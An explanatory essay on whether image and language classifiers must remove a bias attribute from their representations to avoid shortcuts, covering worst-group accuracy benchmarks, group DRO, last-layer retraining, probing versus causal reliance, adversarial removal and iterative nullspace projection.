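# Must a classifier unlearn a bias attribute to avoid shortcuts?

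## How shortcuts arise and how they are measured

An image classifier learns to label pictures from examples that people have already labelled. These examples often contain accidental regularities. Most of the butterfly pictures in ImageNet, a large public image collection, also show flowers, so a network can label many of them correctly by responding to the flowers. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a property that accompanies the label in the training data but doesn't define it. The rule fails when one appears without the other. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite a more worrying case, in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their chest X-rays.

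A bias attribute, which many papers call a "spurious attribute", is a property that should not decide the label. A property that does define the label, such as the insect itself, is a core feature. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls an example bias-aligned if relying on the shortcut gives the correct label, and bias-conflicting if it gives the wrong one. Researchers agree that a good classifier should label both kinds correctly, but they disagree about which part of the network is responsible when it doesn't, and therefore about what has to change to fix it.

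The parts in question are the representation and the head. A feature extractor φ, which makes up nearly the whole network, turns an image x into a vector h = φ(x), the representation. The head is a last, usually linear, layer that turns this vector into a prediction. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, write the whole classifier as

f(x) = softmax(Wh + b),

where W and b are the weights of the head and softmax converts its scores into probabilities. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts all these numbers together to minimise the average loss over the n training examples,

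(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is small when the model gives the correct label yᵢ a high probability. The bias attribute appears nowhere in this formula, and every example counts the same.

### Groups and benchmark datasets

To study shortcuts in controlled conditions, researchers use datasets in which they know each image's bias attribute. They sort the images into groups, one for each combination of a label and an attribute value. One of the most common of these datasets is Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images are birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new scenes. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the bias attribute is the background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land,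 but in the validation and test sets each kind of bird appears equally often on both.

CelebA contains about 200,000 celebrity portraits, and its correlations occur naturally. The usual task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, with gender as the bias attribute. According to *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), women make up over 94% of the blond training images. The group sizes below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

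| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
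| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

In Waterbirds, the background alone gives the right label for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. In CelebA, gender alone is a much poorer guide to hair colour, since only about 24% of the women in the training set are blond and the best guess for both men and women is "not blond". Gender still matters in combination with other evidence, because only 2% of the men are blond and a male face is therefore strong evidence against the label "blond". Blond people are also a minority overall, at about 15% of the training images. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 methods on 12 datasets, lists class imbalance as well as spurious correlation for both Waterbirds and CelebA. Some of the errors on blond men may therefore come from the rarity of the label and have little to do with gender.

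Colored MNIST adds colour to a standard set of grey handwritten digits, but the name covers at least two tasks. In Nam and colleagues' version, the label is one of ten digits, each digit has its own typical colour, and between 95% and 99.5% of the training images follow this pairing. The older version, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), has two labels (digits 0–4 and 5–9) and two colours. *Fishr* (2021) reports that this version flips a quarter of the labels at random, and that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in the other, and 10% at test time. A model that uses only shape can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy, and colour predicts the label better than shape in both training sets. In the ten-colour version, the digit fully determines the label, so a model could ignore colour without losing accuracy.

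Even the ten-colour task has variants. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) distinguishes datasets that colour the digit from those that colour the background, and reports failing to reproduce Nam and colleagues' published results on the coloured digits. Accuracies on "Colored MNIST" from different papers are comparable only when the papers use the same version.

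### Worst-group accuracy

A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images and wrong on every bias-conflicting one. Average accuracy conceals this, so the usual measure is worst-group accuracy,

WGA(f) = min over all groups g of Acc_g(f),

where Acc_g(f) is the share of images in group g that the classifier f labels correctly. The background-only rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Real networks do better than that, though not by as much as their averages suggest. Sagawa and colleagues applied standard training to a ResNet-50, a common image network, and measured 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

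For the ten-colour digits, researchers more often report accuracy on an unbiased test set, in which every digit appears equally often in every colour. Nam and colleagues found that standard training gave 77.6% accuracy on such a test set when 95% of the training images were bias-aligned, and 35.3% when 99.5% were.

Small differences in worst-group accuracy are unreliable. The smallest CelebA test group has 180 images, so a score near 89% has a standard error of more than two points. Baselines also vary with tuning. For standard training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0% in one experiment and 63.7% after a wider search over settings, while Kirichenko and colleagues report 73.8% with the same type of network. A method that beats standard training by ten points in one paper might therefore show no gain over another paper's baseline. Yang and colleagues also found that improving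 worst-group accuracy can worsen other measures, such as the precision of the worst class (the share of its predicted members that belong to it).

Worst-group accuracy measures how often a classifier is right in the group where it does worst, so it does not directly show whether the representation still contains the bias attribute, or how much the prediction would change if only that attribute changed.

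### Why a low average loss leaves room for the shortcut

The average loss weights each group's loss by the group's share of the training data. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data and landbirds on water 3.8%. If a network cannot fit every image, failing on these two groups raises the average loss least. Sagawa and colleagues created this situation by strongly penalizing large network weights, which keeps a network from fitting its training data exactly. With standard training, the network then classified only 35.7% of the worst group correctly in the training set and 21.3% in the test set, although average test accuracy was 95.7%.

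This cannot be the whole explanation, because large networks trained without such a penalty do fit every training image. In the experiment that gave 60.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, training accuracy was 100% in all four groups. The network classified its 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly, but in a way that did not carry over to new images.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, explain this by memorisation, meaning that a model fits a particular image through incidental details that help with no other image. Two networks could both fit the Waterbirds training set perfectly, one by using the background and memorising the 240 bias-conflicting images, the other by using the bird and memorising the images in which the bird is hard to make out. If the core feature, here the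 bird, is noisy, the second network has to memorise a fixed fraction of the entire dataset, which is more images than the first has to memorise when there are few bias-conflicting examples.

They proved this for a linear model. Memorising an example requires extra weight, so the squared size of the weight vector grows with the number of memorised examples. A solution that uses only the bias attribute needs at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of bias-conflicting examples, while one that uses only the core feature needs at least a multiple of the total number of training examples. When bias-conflicting examples are rare enough, the shortcut is therefore the smaller solution, and gradient descent on data that a linear model can fit perfectly tends towards the direction of the smallest solution. The theorem assumes that fewer than one example in 2,000 is bias-conflicting, far fewer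 than in Waterbirds, so it shows that the mechanism can occur but not that it explains the benchmark results.

In experiments on simulated data with 90% bias-aligned examples and a very noisy core feature, large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, against 28.5% for the best small model. When the groups were balanced, larger models no longer did worse. On CelebA, the same researchers discarded images at random until all four groups were the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with above 60% for large networks trained on all the images with extra weight on the rare groups to even them out. This fits the memorisation account well. Extra weight on the 1,387 blond men does not make them harder to memorise, whereas discarding the other images removes most of what a model using the core feature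 would have to memorise.

Worst-group accuracy falls as the correlation between the label and the bias attribute gets stronger. Kirichenko and colleagues generated versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 95% and 100% of the training images were bias-aligned, and standard training gave worst-group accuracies of 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%. But a strong correlation does not always lower accuracy. When Nam and colleagues trained networks to name the digit in heavily biased Colored MNIST, accuracy on the unbiased test set was 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When they trained networks to name the colour instead, with the digit as the bias attribute, accuracy was 99.97%. They conclude that a bias attribute does harm only if it is easier to learn than the label.

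### Group DRO and the need for attribute labels

The most direct response is to change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), as Sagawa and colleagues formulated it in 2019, minimises the highest group loss rather than the average loss. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups whose loss is currently high, and scales each update by the weight of the example's group.

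With settings tuned for each method, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy over standard training from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, while lowering average accuracy by two to four points. It needs a strong weight penalty or a short training run to work reliably. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has nothing to correct. Without these measures, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as for standard training. Group DRO doesn't constrain the representation, so a network trained with it can succeed whether it has lost the bias attribute or kept it.

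Its main practical drawback is that somebody has to record the bias attribute of every training image. Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, sort methods by where they need such labels:

- **In training and validation.** Group DRO belongs here.
- **In validation only.** Last-layer retraining, the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, freezes the representation and fits a new head on a small labelled set with balanced groups. Other methods use the labels merely to choose settings. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), for example, trains a first network in the standard way and uses its predictions in place of attribute labels when it trains a second.
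- **Nowhere.** Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, find likely groups by clustering the representations, and use no attribute labels even to choose settings.

Attribute labels can matter even when they are used only for validation. Asaad and colleagues found that their method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 92.0% with labels in both the training and validation sets, 86.3% with labels in the validation set only, and 74.2% with none. On Waterbirds it stayed within half a point of 90% in all three settings. They attribute the contrast to the validation sets. Without attribute labels, they chose settings by the accuracy of the worst class, a criterion that Yang and colleagues had found surprisingly effective. In CelebA's validation set, however, blond women outnumber blond men by almost 16 to 1, so accuracy on the blond class is mostly accuracy on women. The Waterbirds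 validation set is balanced by construction, which supplies much of the information that attribute labels would provide. A "label-free" result on Waterbirds is therefore weaker evidence than the same result on CelebA.

### Two answers

Some researchers attribute shortcuts to the representation. Le and colleagues observed that after standard training, images that share a bias attribute cluster together in the representation. Their method breaks up these clusters so that only the classes remain distinct. This is mixing, which draws together images of the same class that differ in the bias attribute. Removal goes further and changes the representation until a probe, a separately trained classifier, can no longer predict the attribute from it.

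The other group attributes shortcuts to the head. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that standard training usually learns the core feature well, even when the predictions follow the background, and that the head just gives the background too much weight. Yazdan Parast and colleagues start from the same explanation. On this view, the representation can keep the bias groups in separate regions, as long as a new head does not use the difference between them.

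Both sides want the same behaviour from the finished classifier, and Le and colleagues themselves write that spurious features in a dataset do no harm as long as the model does not rely on them. The two sides disagree on whether a classifier can stop relying on an attribute that its representation still clearly separates, or whether that separation must be removed first.

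## Separable is not the same as relied on

The disagreement involves four properties that are easily confused. Three of them concern the representation h and one concerns the finished classifier f. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define encoding, decodability and use (here called reliance) separately, and linear separability is a special case of decodability. For a bias attribute a with the values +1 and −1, the definitions are:

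- Encoded: h carries some information about a. In symbols, the mutual information I(h; a) is greater than zero, which holds unless h and a are statistically independent.
- Decodable: some probe R from a chosen family predicts a from h with an average loss below a chosen tolerance, E[ℓ(R(h), a)] < ε. The same attribute can be decodable for a flexible probe and not for a simple one.
- Linearly separable: one flat boundary puts the two attribute values on opposite sides, so that sign(w·h + c) = a for all examples or, in practice, nearly all.
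- Relied on: predictions change when a changes and everything else in the input stays the same. Su and Zhang write this as P(f(x) | do(a = 1)) ≠ P(f(x) | do(a = −1)), where "do" means setting the attribute by intervention.

The "do" matters because comparing images with different attribute values doesn't measure reliance. In the Waterbirds training set, even a perfect classifier gives different predictions for water and land backgrounds, since most birds on water are waterbirds. A test of reliance has to change the background behind the same bird. The share of predictions that flip is a convenient measure, and it includes flips in opposite directions, which can cancel out in the overall distribution.

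Linear separability implies decodability, and decodability implies encoding, provided that the tolerance requires a probe to do better than a guess that ignores h. Neither implication works in reverse. In Su and Zhang's example, a normally distributed quantity M is represented by M², which makes it encoded but not decodable. Knowing M² narrows M to two values, so the representation carries information about M. But no probe can recover the sign, and under squared error the best prediction is always zero, the same as without the representation.

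The gap is smaller for a two-valued attribute a, such as land or water. If a is encoded at all, a flexible enough probe can give better probabilities than the base rate, but a linear probe may still fail. Suppose the representations form four clusters at the corners of a square, with a = 1 at two diagonally opposite corners and a = 0 at the other two. A nonlinear probe can decode a perfectly, but any linear probe misclassifies at least one cluster.

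Separability doesn't imply reliance either. Su and Zhang prove this with a representation made of two independent numbers, M and Z, and a classifier that outputs the sign of Z. A probe recovers M exactly, yet changing M never affects the prediction. The proof is sound but has little bearing on shortcuts, because M is unrelated to the label and so can't help the classifier predict it. The harder case is an attribute that does help predict the label on the training data.

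### An example with two features

Suppose the label y and the attribute a are each +1 or −1 and agree in 95% of training cases. The representation has two coordinates, a core feature h₁ = y + noise and a bias feature h₂ = 3a + noise, with independent normal noise of variance 1. The sign of h₂ equals a in 99.9% of cases, but the sign of h₁ equals y in only 84.1%. We can compare a head that predicts y using the sign of h₁ with one that uses the sign of h₁ + h₂.

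| | Core feature only | Both features equally |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on bias-aligned groups | 84.1% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy on bias-conflicting groups | 84.1% | 7.9% |
| Average training accuracy | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Predictions that flip when only a flips | 0% | 91.9% |
| Accuracy of a probe for a | 99.9% | 99.9% |

For a bias-aligned example, the sum h₁ + h₂ is on average 4 units on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of √2, so the second head is right with probability Φ(4/√2) = 99.8%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a bias-conflicting example, the core feature contributes +1 on average and the bias feature −3, so the probability falls to Φ(−2/√2) = 7.9%. Both heads use the same representation, so a probe for the attribute a cannot distinguish a classifier that ignores the attribute from one that mostly follows it.

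Standard training prefers the equal-weight head because it minimises an average. Compared with the core-only head, the equal-weight head gains almost 16 points of accuracy on 95% of the data and loses 76 points on the remaining 5%, for a net gain of 11 points. The gradient points the same way. If training starts from the core-only head and uses the logistic loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight on h₂ is

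−3 × (0.95 − 0.05) × (average probability given to the wrong label).

This is negative, so giving h₂ some weight reduces the loss. With squared error, the best linear weights have an exact solution: 0.213 on h₁ and 0.212 on h₂. This is almost the same as the equal-weight head.

A more complex head would not avoid the shortcut. The attribute agrees with the label 95% of the time in this training distribution, so the most accurate rule of any kind relies on it, scoring about 96% on average but only about 32% on the bias-conflicting groups. If the groups are balanced, the factor 0.95 − 0.05 becomes 0.5 − 0.5, the gradient vanishes, and the best linear head puts no weight on h₂. This is the idea behind last-layer retraining, which changes the head but not the representation.

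The example also shows how a probe can mislead. If h₂ were deleted, the sign of h₁ would still predict a with 80.7% accuracy on the training data, because h₁ follows y and y usually agrees with a. On balanced data, the accuracy would be 50%. A probe for the bias attribute therefore needs data with balanced groups, or it may detect only the label.

### The argument for removal

The case for removing the attribute can be set out as two premises and a conclusion:

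- If the representation does not encode an attribute, the classifier cannot rely on it.
- If the representation encodes an attribute, the classifier will rely on it.
- Therefore a classifier avoids relying on an attribute exactly when its representation does not encode it.

The premise about missing information makes removal sufficient, and the premise about encoded information makes it necessary.

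A classifier's errors may depend on a bias attribute even if a probe predicts that attribute only at random. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) includes the assumption that a model cannot use such a property, but a weak probe may miss what a more complex later layer can extract. Accuracy can also depend on the attribute a when the representation h carries no information about it. Suppose that a and the label y are independent, each takes the values 1 and −1, and h = ya. Each value of a goes with h = 1 half the time, so h carries no information about a. Yet a classifier that outputs h is always right when a = 1 and always wrong when a = −1. Equal accuracy across the groups that share a label follows if h carries no information about a within each class, I(h; a | y) = 0. The example is artificial, but it is a reason to run the probe separately within each class.

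The premise that classifiers use whatever they encode has much weaker support. It is false in general, since the core-only head above is a counterexample. It might still hold for networks after standard training, which rewards using any pattern that predicts the label.

In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small convolutional network to distinguish squares, ovals and hearts in images where each shape tended to appear in its own part of the frame. When about 60% of the training images followed this pattern, the correlation did not hurt accuracy on a test set without it, and even helped slightly. The network still represented shapes in the same position as faintly similar, which it did not do after training on unbiased data. It therefore encoded position without losing accuracy,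 though it may have relied on position a little, since three of six images it scored as borderline squares were other shapes on the left, where squares usually appeared. Intervening on the encoded information can test reliance more directly.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing to test whether a model relies on a property. They delete the property from a trained model's representation and observe whether the model gets worse at its task. If it does not, the model was not relying on the property in that representation, however well a probe could read it.

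They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and six linguistic properties such as part of speech. To delete a property, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the directions the probe used from the representation, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until the probe's accuracy was within one point of always guessing the most common value, then passed the edited vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. Since any deletion may do damage, they compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions. They also gave the property back to the model and retrained the later layers, to see whether the damage came from losing that property or something else deleted with it.

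The table gives their results in percent for text whose words were visible to the model. Before any deletion, word-prediction accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Most common value | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
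| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify phrase boundaries from BERT's representations with 83% to 85% accuracy, yet deleting that information slightly improved word prediction. Deleting coarse part of speech, which was only a little easier to decode, lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, although six are too few to establish a general pattern. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because deleting them removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random deletion did nearly as much harm.

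The phrase-boundary result also depends on the setting. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, deleting the boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, somewhat more than random deletion did. They suggest that the model uses boundary information in earlier layers and that it is left over at the end. Defenders of retraining the head need the final layer to ignore leftover shortcut information in the same way. But phrase boundaries were not an easy shortcut to a label, so the experiment refutes the general premise without showing what happens when a background strongly predicts the label.

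### Later experiments on decodability and behaviour

A similar mismatch appears in image models. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each, to count simple shapes. They then copied vectors from one image's computation into another's to see whether the predicted count would change to match. In the last layers, a linear probe could read the count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but copying that patch's vector had no effect. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, yet copying the vector could change the prediction. A low probe score is therefore poor evidence that a network does not use a piece of information. This is consistent with the premise about missing information, since a weakly decodable count is still partly encoded.

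In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small transformers to close nested brackets correctly. A probe's estimate of the nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, yet deleting the directions the probe used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection. In another test, however, the depth directions helped determine where the model attended, so the model may have used depth at an earlier step than the one where deleting it had no effect.

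Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six sizes of the Pythia language model through eight stages of training. From the first stage, probes ranked positive cases above negative ones at least 99% of the time. Xun then steered the models by adding the probe's direction to their internal vectors. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, the effect on the answers was indistinguishable from that of random directions. *Representation Without Control* (2026) likewise reports a condition that a probe could detect in a Gemma model but steering could not control. Steering is a weaker test than deletion because the direction that best predicts a variable need not be the one later layers use. A model could therefore use the variable and still not respond to steering.

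*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that many probes can reach the same accuracy through different directions, and their success doesn't show which direction, if any, the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a direction that the model partly used. Their probe separated true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B, and removing its entire direction changed 18.1% of the model's true-or-false answers. They then split the model's internal vectors into thousands of smaller features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features changed 6% when they mattered only to the probe and 1% when they were chosen at random.

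Deleting what a probe finds can make behaviour worse. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which a small language model does worse than chance at a task involving repeated names. A probe could detect whether a name had appeared before, so the direction it used was a plausible cause of the errors. But the more of that direction was removed, the stronger the model's preference for the wrong answer became.

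Most of these experiments don't involve bias attributes, but Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested race in mortgage decisions. They used 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. Gemma-3-12B approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names. Changing the name flipped the decision in only 22 pairs, or about 1.5%. Yet inside the model, the average difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer until just before the end. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), race and gender similarly changed an internal measure of a user's expertise but had little effect on the reading level of the answers, whereas socioeconomic status affected behaviour as well.

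Of these experiments, the mortgage study also provides the best argument for removal. When Tripathy and Buckmann added the average racial difference to the middle layers at 40 times its normal size, almost all of 32 approved applications with White-associated names became denials. That change is far larger than any a name produces, so it does not show that the model relies on race in normal use. Their other tests are more realistic. An automated search found instructions that produced approval rates of 37.6% for White-associated names and 10.0% for Black-associated names, although these instructions said to consider the applicant's name. Fine-tuning just 5,888 of the model's 12 billion parameters also produced a consistent bias. Retraining may therefore turn an attribute that a classifier currently does not use back into a shortcut, and removing the attribute would make that harder. This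 argument concerns future changes and does not settle whether the attribute needs to be removed from the present classifier.

Sometimes a model does use a nuisance attribute that it encodes. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that language models represent an argument's validity and its conclusion's plausibility along closely aligned directions. Steering along the plausibility direction changed judgements of validity, and plausibility biased the answers more in models whose two directions were more closely aligned. Separating the directions reduced the bias and improved accuracy.

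Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, comes closest to testing the two-feature example on real data. Klein fitted many linear classifiers to the representations of two frozen language models. The purpose was to evaluate probes, but a linear classifier on a frozen representation is also what this debate calls a head. One task was to distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses', with gender as the bias attribute. When gender agreed with occupation in 90% of the training texts, 65 of the 70 standard classifiers on one model were statistically equivalent to the best in accuracy. Yet editing only the gender in a biography moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the average distance between nurses and surgeons. When the training texts were balanced, the average shift among the most accurate classifiers was at most 8%.

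On this task, the head's training data largely determined how much it relied on gender, while the representation stayed the same. Balancing the training data was less effective on restaurant reviews, where the task was to judge a customer's opinion of the service and the bias attribute was their opinion of the food. Even after balanced training, editing the food opinion shifted the service score by up to 28% of the distance between classes in one model. The directions for the two opinions were close, with a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, so a head that uses the most obvious direction for the service opinion also picks up the food opinion.

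## Removing the attribute from the representation

Removal addresses this overlap between attribute and label by changing the representation rather than the head. Researchers remove the attribute either during training, by optimizing the feature extractor against a classifier that predicts it, or after training, by projecting it out of the network's representation.

### Training against an adversary

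Adversarial removal adds a third part to the network. The feature extractor φ and the head g predict the label y as before. An attribute classifier d, called the adversary, predicts the bias attribute a from the same representation φ(x). Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold φ fixed and train d to predict a as well as it can.
2. Hold d fixed and update φ and g so that g predicts the label well and d predicts the attribute badly.

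The second step makes the adversary out of date, so the first step trains it again on the new representation. Together, the steps pursue a minimax objective,

min over φ and g, max over d: E[ℓ(g(φ(x)), y)] − λ E[ℓ(d(φ(x)), a)],

where λ sets how much removal counts relative to accuracy. The adversary's loss has a minus sign, so maximising over d makes the adversary as accurate as possible, while minimising over φ makes it inaccurate. If even the best adversary ends up no better than a guess that ignores the image, no classifier of its type can decode the attribute.

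Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, combined the two steps into one with a gradient reversal layer, which sits between the representation and the adversary. In the forward pass it leaves the representation unchanged, and in the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −λ. The adversary's own weights receive the normal gradient and improve. The feature extractor's weights θ receive the reversed one, so with step size η they change by

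θ ← θ − η(∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_a/∂θ),

where L_y and L_a are the losses of the head and the adversary. The original purpose was to transfer a classifier from one dataset to another. The attribute was the dataset an image came from, and reversal made the two sets of features, in the words of *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), "as indistinguishable as possible for the domain classifier".

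Gradient reversal has a flaw when the adversary is held fixed. It rewards the feature extractor for making the adversary wrong, but an adversary that is always wrong about a two-valued attribute reveals as much as one that is always right. Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, therefore used a confusion loss, which rewards uncertainty. If the adversary gives probabilities p₁, …, p_K to the K attribute values, the loss is

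L_conf = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ.

The cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the adversary's prediction is lowest when the adversary gives each of the K attribute values probability 1/K. For a two-valued attribute, it is 0.69 when both values get probability 0.5 and 2.31 when one gets 0.99, whether or not that value is correct.

The algorithm trains the attribute classifier until its loss stops falling, then updates the rest of the network to reduce the label loss plus 0.1 times the confusion loss, and repeats. It can remove several attributes at once, with one classifier for each. The attribute labels can come from a separate set of images, so the main training set doesn't need them.

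### The age and gender experiments

Alvi and colleagues tested the method on photographs of actors from the film website IMDb, where the women tend to be younger than the men. In one experiment, the network estimated age while the algorithm removed gender. In two others, the network classified gender while the algorithm removed age. One of these used a training set of only young women and older men, and the other used only older women and young men. All the test sets had equal numbers of men and women at each age.

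| Task | Training images | Attribute removed | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Women tend to be younger | Gender | 78.9% | 78.1% |
| Gender | Women aged 0–30, men 40 and over | Age | 70% | 86% |
| Gender | Women aged 40 and over, men 0–30 | Age | 62% | 82% |

Removal greatly improved accuracy in the two extreme cases. In the age task, it lowered accuracy by almost a point but made the predictions for men and women more alike. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of predicted ages, which is zero if they are identical, fell from 0.049 to 0.027. Men and women had the same distribution of true ages, so some bias remained.

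The extreme results are surprising because these training sets contain no bias-conflicting examples. If the adversary saw only images from these sets, a person's gender would be enough to tell whether they were young or old, so removing age completely would also remove gender. The method may have avoided this because the network started from features already trained to recognise faces and the algorithm gave removal a fairly low weight.

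In a further experiment, the researchers trained networks to classify age, gender, ancestral origin or head pose, and removed the other three attributes from each network at once. The accuracy of attribute classifiers fell to within five percentage points of chance in nine of the 12 cases. In the age network, accuracy in predicting gender fell from 99% to 56%, where chance is 50%. Ancestral origin was the hardest attribute to remove, in the pose network, where accuracy in predicting it fell from 88% to 39%, against a chance level of 25%. Accuracy on the networks' own tasks fell from 79% to 74% for age, but stayed the same or rose by a point for the other three.

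### A defeated adversary does not prove removal

A low score for the adversary may only mean that this adversary failed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that adversarial training reduced the demographic information in text representations but could leave some behind. They concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and recommended checking it with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data. Using stronger adversaries, or several at once, sometimes helped, but no setting was best in every case. Adversarial training can also be hard to get working at all. *BLIND* (2022) reports that it was "highly unstable and impractical" on the paper's own tasks.

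Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that adversarial training can fail to remove an attribute for reasons other than a weak adversary. They considered a representation in which the core and bias features occupy separate coordinates, followed by a linear layer that adversarial training can adjust. Under certain assumptions about the examples nearest the decision boundary, they proved that some setting of this layer keeps part of the bias feature yet gives the adversary exactly the same accuracy as complete removal. This setting also separates the classes by a wider margin, because the bias feature agrees with the label on the hardest examples and pushes them further from the boundary. Training to classify the label therefore favours this setting over complete removal.

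They then trained RoBERTa, a language model, on real text. One task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, with negation words such as "nobody" as the bias attribute. To measure the shortcut, they compared a model's accuracy on bias-conflicting examples with that of a clean model, trained on data in which the attribute never varied:

spuriousness = |1 − Acc(f) / Acc(clean model)|.

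Adversarial removal lowered this score on the contradiction task, but the score stayed well above zero. On two sets of tweets, where the attribute was the author's gender or race, it did not significantly reduce the score. When the researchers started from a clean classifier for the contradiction task, adversarial removal made it rely on negation.

On the contradiction task, the adversary's accuracy stopped falling near the rate at which attribute and label agreed. As in the two-feature example, a probe can predict the attribute that accurately on biased data from the label alone, so pushing the adversary down to 50% would destroy information about the label. But an accuracy equal to the agreement rate does not prove that the attribute was removed, because a representation that still contains it can produce the same accuracy.

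### Iterative nullspace projection

Removal after training avoids the contest between two networks. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the cycle of probing and deletion that amnesic probing uses. For a two-valued attribute, the weights of each linear probe form a vector w, and the method deletes this direction by replacing every representation h with

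h − w(w·h)/‖w‖².

The probe's score w·h is now zero for every example, so it can no longer predict the attribute. The next round trains a new probe, and each round removes one dimension from the representation. After the last round, the head can be retrained on the remaining dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Before removal, a linear probe separated words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of removal, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, did no better than chance. So if one nonlinear probe can't recover the attribute, another still might.

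The method's drawbacks grew as the attribute became more correlated with the label. In one experiment, a model classified tweets as positive or negative in sentiment, and the attribute was whether the tweet used African American English. The researchers varied this variety's share of the positive tweets and gave it the opposite share of the negative ones. The gap in the table is the difference, within a class, between the shares of tweets that the model classified correctly in the two language varieties.

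| Share of positive tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

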